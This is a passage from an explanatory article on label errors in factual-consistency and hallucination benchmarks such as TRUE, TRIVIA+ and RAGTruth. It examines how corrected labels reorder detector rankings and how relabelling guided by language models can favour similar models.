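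These are minimum estimates, because the program missed many errors. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the crowd workers confirmed errors in 5.8% of the validation set. Experts also checked photographs the program hadn't flagged and found 16% of them mislabelled, which puts the total at about 20%.

Correcting the known label errors left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal is unavoidable, since a model can't match both the wrong label and the right one. When labels are yes or no, as in factual consistency, correcting a set of wrong labels exactly reverses the ranking on that set.

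The larger models' predictions matched the wrong labels more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that these models had learned the annotators' habits, or that developers had chosen designs that scored well on the faulty labels. The selection of photographs may also have contributed, because ResNet-50 helped to find the suspect labels and generated the proposed replacements, which could favour similar models such as ResNet-18.

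Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled photographs at random to see how common mislabelled ones had to be before the overall ranking changed. Mislabelled photographs with a clear replacement label made up 2.9% of the test data at first. When they reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. A benchmark with few label errors can therefore rank models correctly even if some models reproduce the annotators' mistakes, but the same models could be ranked wrongly on a noisier dataset.

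### Wrong test labels in TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues used TRIVIA+, the collection of answers based on long texts, to test directly how label errors affect the scores of factual-consistency detectors. They scored the same detectors against the cleaned human labels and four noisy versions. In three versions, they changed 15% of the labels. The first had random changes, the second used the votes of selected annotators who had disagreed with the final label, and the third used dissenting votes chosen at random from all annotators. The fourth version replaced the human labels with the verdicts of a language model, which was right about 75% of the time. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

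| Test labels | Claude, basic prompt | Claude, prompt with examples | Claude, optimised prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 74.9 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Random changes | 66.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| Selected annotators' dissenting votes | 72.4 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| Random dissenting votes | 70.7 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Language model's verdicts | – | 93.0 | 91.3 | 68.5 |

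For the three prompted detectors, the formula predicts scores of 67.4, 66.7 and 65.3 after random label changes, all within about a point of the measured scores. The order of the detectors stayed the same. The formula fits the fine-tuned model less well, perhaps because Chen and colleagues set that model's threshold to maximise F1 instead of accuracy.

The dissenting votes lowered the prompted detectors' scores much less than random label changes did, although the share of wrong labels was the same. Chen and colleagues suspect that these votes fall on difficult answers, which the detectors often get wrong too. The formula for shared mistakes supports this, because it implies that the prompted detectors misjudged 42% to 44% of the answers that the selected annotators mislabelled, compared with 25% to 28% of all answers.

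Using the language model's verdicts as labels had the largest effect. Claude with examples in its prompt scored 93.0% on them, about 19 points above its true accuracy. By the same formula, about 22 of its 26 mistakes per 100 answers must have been on answers the labelling model also got wrong. The optimised prompt is slightly less accurate than the fine-tuned model on clean labels but leads it by almost 23 points on the language model's labels. Labels from a language model can therefore strongly favour detectors that use a similar model and prompt, even when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

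### Wrong training labels

Wrong test labels change only a metric's measured score, but wrong labels in training data change the metric itself. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong training labels by training or prompting the detectors with noisy labels and scoring them on clean ones.

The fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of label error. Claude with examples in its prompt stayed between 0.685 and 0.692, probably because it used only three labelled examples. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues describe errors that depend on the text as especially harmful, but they found no significant difference between the effects of those and random errors. Random errors gave the fine-tuned model its lowest F1 but also its highest accuracy, 73.2%.

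If the same annotators label the training and test data, a model can learn their mistakes. It then becomes less accurate, but it also agrees with the wrong test labels more often, so its score may not fall. The loss of accuracy is visible in this experiment because the test labels are clean, but an ordinary benchmark with noisy labels could hide it.

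## What happened to rankings when labels were corrected

In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues checked the labels of the 80 texts that all three of the best metrics had apparently misjudged, and found that 35 were wrong. Labels were also wrong for 27 of 100 texts that only one or two of the three had apparently misjudged, and for 10 of 100 random texts.

Because the 10% figure comes from only 100 texts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If every text had the same chance of selection, about 77 of the 100 were claims from VitaminC and FEVER, so the sample gives little information about summaries or chatbot replies.

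Honovich and colleagues didn't correct the datasets or rescore the metrics, but their counts suggested a way to correct labels with less work. The more metrics disagree with a label, the more likely it is to be wrong, so people can recheck only the disputed labels. Later audits have mostly worked this way.

### GPT-4 rises and DeBERTa falls

Nahum and colleagues took 160 texts from each of four datasets in TRUE, 640 in total. An ensemble of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, each with four different prompts, labelled every text. Where its label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the text without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements. The other original labels stayed the same.

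| Dataset | Labels disputed | Labels wrong | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

That comes to about 84 wrong labels, or 13%. Some are obvious mistakes. One BEGIN passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but annotators marked the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent. In MNBM, annotators accepted a summary in which police stop a boy for "driving a taxi on a night taxi", when he was actually driving a tractor.

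The two experts agreed on 75.7% of the texts they reviewed before discussing them and on 93.2% afterwards. In 69% of the changes, an expert who had accepted a text switched to rejecting it, so even careful readers had missed errors. Crowd workers with minimal screening labelled 400 of the same texts, and their agreement was barely above chance (κ = 0.07). Of the texts that three workers unanimously called consistent, 38% were inconsistent under both the original and the corrected labels, so relabelling the datasets with these workers would have added errors.

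Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both sets of labels. Seven were prompted language models. The other two were versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model, which the team had fine-tuned on other texts from the same four datasets. One of these had already been trained on entailment using MNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

| Model | ROC AUC, original | ROC AUC, corrected | Rank | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
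|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3 → 1 | 73% | 83% |
| DeBERTa with NLI training | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 → 2 | 87% | 87% |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6 → 3 | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4 → 4 | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.91 | 5 → 5 | 70% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7 → 6 | 52% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 8 → 7 | 62% | 68% |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 → 8 | 76% | 73% |
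| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 9 → 9 | 66% | 72% |

The plain DeBERTa's fall is the clearest result, since its score dropped by 0.04 while every prompted model's rose by between 0.09 and 0.12. GPT-4's first place is less secure, because it leads the NLI-trained DeBERTa by 0.02 and each score, based on 640 texts, has a standard error of about 0.01. When the models are ranked by accuracy, the NLI-trained DeBERTa stays first, four points ahead of GPT-4, and the plain DeBERTa falls from second to sixth instead of eighth. PaLM2's climb from sixth to third looks bigger than it is because four models started level at 0.81.

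### Whether DeBERTa had learned the annotators' mistakes

Nahum and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa had learned the annotators' mistakes from its training labels, which came from the same datasets as the test labels. Their accuracy figures allow a rough check, because correcting 84 labels can only affect the results on those 84 texts. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by three points, or about 19 texts. It must therefore have matched the wrong label on about 52 of the 84 and the right one on about 32. The same calculation for some of the other models gives:

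| Model | Accuracy on the 556 unchanged labels | Accuracy on the 84 corrected labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 78% | 39% |
| DeBERTa with NLI training | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 72% | 73% |

The published accuracies are rounded, so the last column could be off by about four points. A model whose mistakes were unrelated to the annotators' would do about equally well on the texts they labelled correctly and the texts they mislabelled, as Mistral does. Both versions of DeBERTa do far worse on the mislabelled texts.

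The original labels called too few texts consistent, and DeBERTa seems to have learned to do the same, which may be enough to explain its low accuracy on the mislabelled texts. It accepted 36% of them as consistent, about the same share as for other texts, although 58% actually were. Accepting 36% at random would have given an accuracy of 48%. DeBERTa's accuracy was 39%, a difference of about eight texts, which is too few to tell whether it had also learned more specific mistakes.

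A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Nahum and colleagues reversed training labels that contradicted the ensemble's high-confidence predictions, and the fine-tuned models' ROC AUC on the corrected test labels rose by up to 4%. Reversing randomly chosen labels didn't help. But they had also used the ensemble to choose which test labels to review, so some of the gain may come from the models becoming more like the ensemble.

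Correcting labels also changed rankings in text-to-SQL, where systems turn questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares system rankings before and after label corrections and reports only a weak correlation between them. In its lists of changed results, CHESS gained 26 answers and lost 4, while the fine-tuned model SFT CodeS-15B gained 9 and lost 13.

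### Corrections and removals

Seo and colleagues studied newer verifiers using 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) checked every claim, and at least one model disagreed with the label on 40% of them. Another language model then assessed the reasoning behind these verdicts and discarded cases where it was weak, which left 344 claims for people to read. Of these, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and in the other 68 the label was right and the verifier was wrong.

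The team corrected the 117 labels, removed the 159 ambiguous claims and ranked nine verifiers that it had not used to detect these problems. The 7B version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first.

The published ranking combines the effects of correcting labels and removing ambiguous claims. Seo and colleagues also report each verifier's score on the ambiguous claims alone, so the effect of removal can be estimated separately. The middle column of this table shows that estimate, which assumes that macro F1 is a simple average over claims. That assumption is only approximately right.

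| Verifier | Original set | Ambiguous claims removed | Labels also corrected | Rank at each stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 3, 2, 2 |
| R1-Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 | 77.0 | 82.9 | 4, 4, 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 75.0 | 81.2 | 6, 6, 6 |
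| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.1 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 9, 9, 9 |

Removal accounts for about half of the rise in most scores and by itself puts o1 ahead of MiniCheck. The corrections then move MiniCheck below the two R1 models, which are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on another model's reasoning. Some of the margins are small, with MiniCheck half a point behind fourth place and level with sixth to one decimal place.

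Removing the ambiguous claims is harder to defend than correcting the mislabelled ones. On the ambiguous claims, o1 scored 9.4, Llama 3.1 8B 13.5 and MiniCheck 30.9. Seo and colleagues call this order unintuitive and suspect that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation for most of it is that a claim could enter this group only if a prompted language model had disagreed with its label. Other prompted models tend to disagree with the label too, which is why they score far below chance. Dropping these claims removes many apparent mistakes by prompted models and fewer by MiniCheck, even though careful readers could defend either label.

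This is less of a problem for the corrections, because two people had to agree that each label was wrong. The scores again imply that o1 matched about 109 of the 117 corrected labels and MiniCheck about 87. MiniCheck's 74% on these labels is not far below its 82% on the other claims. Its fall has a different cause from DeBERTa's, since MiniCheck didn't repeat most of the annotators' mistakes. It fell because the prompted models did unusually well on labels that other prompted models had picked out.

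MiniCheck's rank also depends on which datasets are averaged. It is second among the nine ranked verifiers on the claims from LLM-AggreFact, even after the corrections, with 86.7 against 88.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85.4 for o1. But it scores only 60.0 on CoverBench, against 81.9 for o1. CoverBench is one of the three added datasets, and it includes tables and requires more complex reasoning.

Prompts matter about as much as some of these label changes. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1's score on the corrected set rose from 85.4 to 88.7 and Qwen's rose from 81.2 to 83.9, above R1-Qwen's score without examples.

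### Adjudicators who could see the models' reasons

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked two sets of news summaries, QAGS-CNNDM and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for hallucinations in each summary, gave a reason and quoted the offending words. Two of the researchers then reviewed summaries where the label and the two models did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-CNNDM but only the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

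| Dataset and labels | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| QAGS-CNNDM, original | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| QAGS-CNNDM, adjudicated | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| SummEval, original | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| SummEval, adjudicated (estimate) | 91.0% | 90.7% |

Both models scored higher on both datasets, and on these figures their order stayed the same, but the SummEval estimate is doubtful. In the 100 cases they reviewed, the adjudicators sided with both models against the label 55 times, with Gemini alone 20 times and with GPT alone 3 times. GPT therefore gained 58 correct judgements and lost 20, while Gemini gained 75 and lost 3. If the other 142 cases went the same way, GPT's accuracy would be about 94% and Gemini's about 98%, which would reverse their order. The same arithmetic reproduces the QAGS-CNNDM results exactly, so the problem seems to be in how the team extrapolated.

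The procedure also favoured the models. The adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons before deciding, and they used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, and each model had one of the five votes. When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-CNNDM and 87% on SummEval. Some of this agreement must be due to persuasion, since a specific quotation and a fluent reason are hard to ignore. But a quotation also helps a reader find a real error, and the study can't separate the two effects because it had no group of adjudicators who didn't see the models' output.

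Nahum and colleagues avoided this by hiding the verdicts. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), an audit of two datasets for translating sentences into formal logic, annotators similarly corrected the data without access to the outputs of the models being evaluated.

### Errors that nobody disputed

A larger weakness of all three re-annotations is that nobody reviewed a label if the models and the original annotators made the same mistake. In Nahum and colleagues' sample, the ensemble agreed with about 458 labels, which all counted as correct. If 5% of those were wrong, about 23 more errors would remain, and models that resemble the ensemble would get credit for repeating most of them.

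Experience with photographs suggests such errors are common. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in one collection, and almost all of those in another. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) is a corrected set of questions about long documents. The corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently and apparently wrongly. According to the paper, the overall error rate is still unknown, and only a random audit could establish it.

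Seo and colleagues left the models that detected label errors out of their ranking, which removes the most obvious source of bias. Nahum and colleagues included theirs, and GPT-4 and PaLM2, which made up their ensemble, took first and third place in the corrected ranking. Membership in the ensemble can't explain most of their rise, because Llama 3 and both Mistral models were outside it and gained nearly as much ROC AUC. Similarly, Qwen, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o1 each gained about 12 points in Seo and colleagues' results, though of the three only o1 shares a developer with any of the detecting models.

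But an unrelated model can also resemble the detectors if it is given the same instructions. Seo and colleagues took the instructions for the four detectors and the ranked language models from the same earlier fact-checking system. MiniCheck was the only ranked verifier that didn't use them. These instructions seem to make models lenient. With them, o1 judged about 86% of the ambiguous claims to be supported. Adding the nine examples lowered that to about 60%, close to MiniCheck's 56%.

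A lenient detector mainly disputes labels of "inconsistent", so those are the labels that people review. Most of Seo and colleagues' corrections changed "inconsistent" to "consistent". In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, the inconsistent class shrank from 47 summaries to 21, and at most 12 of the 26 removed were ambiguous. Atasoy and colleagues instead told the models that they were experts in detecting hallucinations and asked them to find any. In the 100 SummEval cases, 56 labels changed to "inconsistent" and 22 to "consistent".

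AggreFact-CNN includes summaries from SummEval, so the two teams moved the labels of closely related data in opposite directions. Seo and colleagues' corrections help lenient metrics, while Atasoy and colleagues' help strict ones. Both teams may have found real errors, since a dataset can contain many errors in each direction. To find out which kind is more common, someone would have to review a random sample rather than cases chosen by a model.

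The error rates from these audits are therefore hard to apply to other data. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% mislabelled or ambiguous claims to the original benchmarks. They had already filtered out about 42% of claims as unverifiable and balanced the two labels, and they did not read most of the remaining claims.

### New labels for RAGTruth

The largest re-annotation is of RAGTruth. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 2,675 answers from the test set with their human labels. The model flagged 1,546 answers, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They found unsupported passages in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as clean. The number of answers with at least one hallucination rose by a factor of 1.68, which would take their share from about 35% to nearly 60%.

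Unlike the other teams, Yu and colleagues also checked a random sample of 70 labels that the model had not disputed. They found more than 98% correct, which means at most one error. This is useful evidence, but one error in 70 is still compatible with an error rate of almost 8%.

Some of the new errors are indisputable. One answer gives the number of people who fell ill on a ship as "100 passengers and 5 crew", when the source gives a total of 100, made up of 95 passengers and 5 crew. Whether others count as errors depends on how much a writer may infer. One answer describes Turkey as a common route to Syria for people joining a terrorist group, where the source describes it as the easiest place to enter from. Yu and colleagues attributed 39% of the added passages to unsupported generalisation and another 18% to inferences stated as fact. Seo and colleagues would probably have classed some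 of these as ambiguous.

That may be one reason Seo and colleagues changed so few labels in RAGTruth. They started with 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, and ended with 50 supported, 43 unsupported and 7 ambiguous. Their claims were also mostly single sentences, while Yu and colleagues labelled whole answers. If annotators overlook an error in 5% of sentences, 40% of ten-sentence answers contain an overlooked error, so the two results contradict each other less than they appear to.

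In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (August 2026), Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat asked three language models to judge RAGTruth answers, including 176 that the original annotators had marked as clean. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged hallucinations in 74.4% of the 176, Llama 3.1 70B in 78.4% and Gemma 2 27B in 97.7%.

These percentages are poor evidence of how many labels are wrong. A fine-tuned detector had flagged the 176 answers as the most suspicious tenth of those marked as clean, so they were not a random sample. Even if all of Qwen's judgements were correct, that would be 131 wrong labels among roughly 1,750 answers marked as clean, or 7.5%.

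The judges also flagged nearly every answer. Qwen found hallucinations in about 98% of the answers that the annotators had marked as faulty, so its verdict did little to separate the two groups. Gemma flagged more than 94% of answers even after a program had deleted every claim that looked unsupported. The judges agreed only weakly with each other (κ between 0.07 and 0.48). Mulakkayala and colleagues say they can't tell whether the judges were finding overlooked errors or rejecting sound answers. Yu and colleagues' figures are better evidence, because people confirmed each change.

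It is less clear how the new labels change the ranking of detectors, because Yu and colleagues compare detectors only on revised labels. They used their own labels and RAGTruth++, an earlier re-annotation of 408 summaries and question-answering responses that increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Their system, RT4CHART, which splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one, ranks first on both. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, has a precision above 90% on both but finds only 54.5% of the faulty answers under Yu and colleagues' labels and 23.3% on RAGTruth++. A detector trained on labels that leave many errors unmarked would be expected to miss many errors, but there are no scores on the original labels to confirm this explanation.

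The language model that works best inside RT4CHART also differs between the two revisions. On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART's F1 is 0.887 with GLM-4.7 and 0.776 with GPT-4o mini. On Yu and colleagues' labels, it is 0.795 with GLM-4.7 and 0.845 with GPT-4o mini. GLM-4.7 finds at least 98% of the faulty answers in both sets but raises more false alarms, which lowers its precision to 0.663 on Yu and colleagues' set. That set is larger and includes texts written from Yelp data, which RAGTruth++ leaves out, so the reversal may come from the different texts as well as the different annotators.
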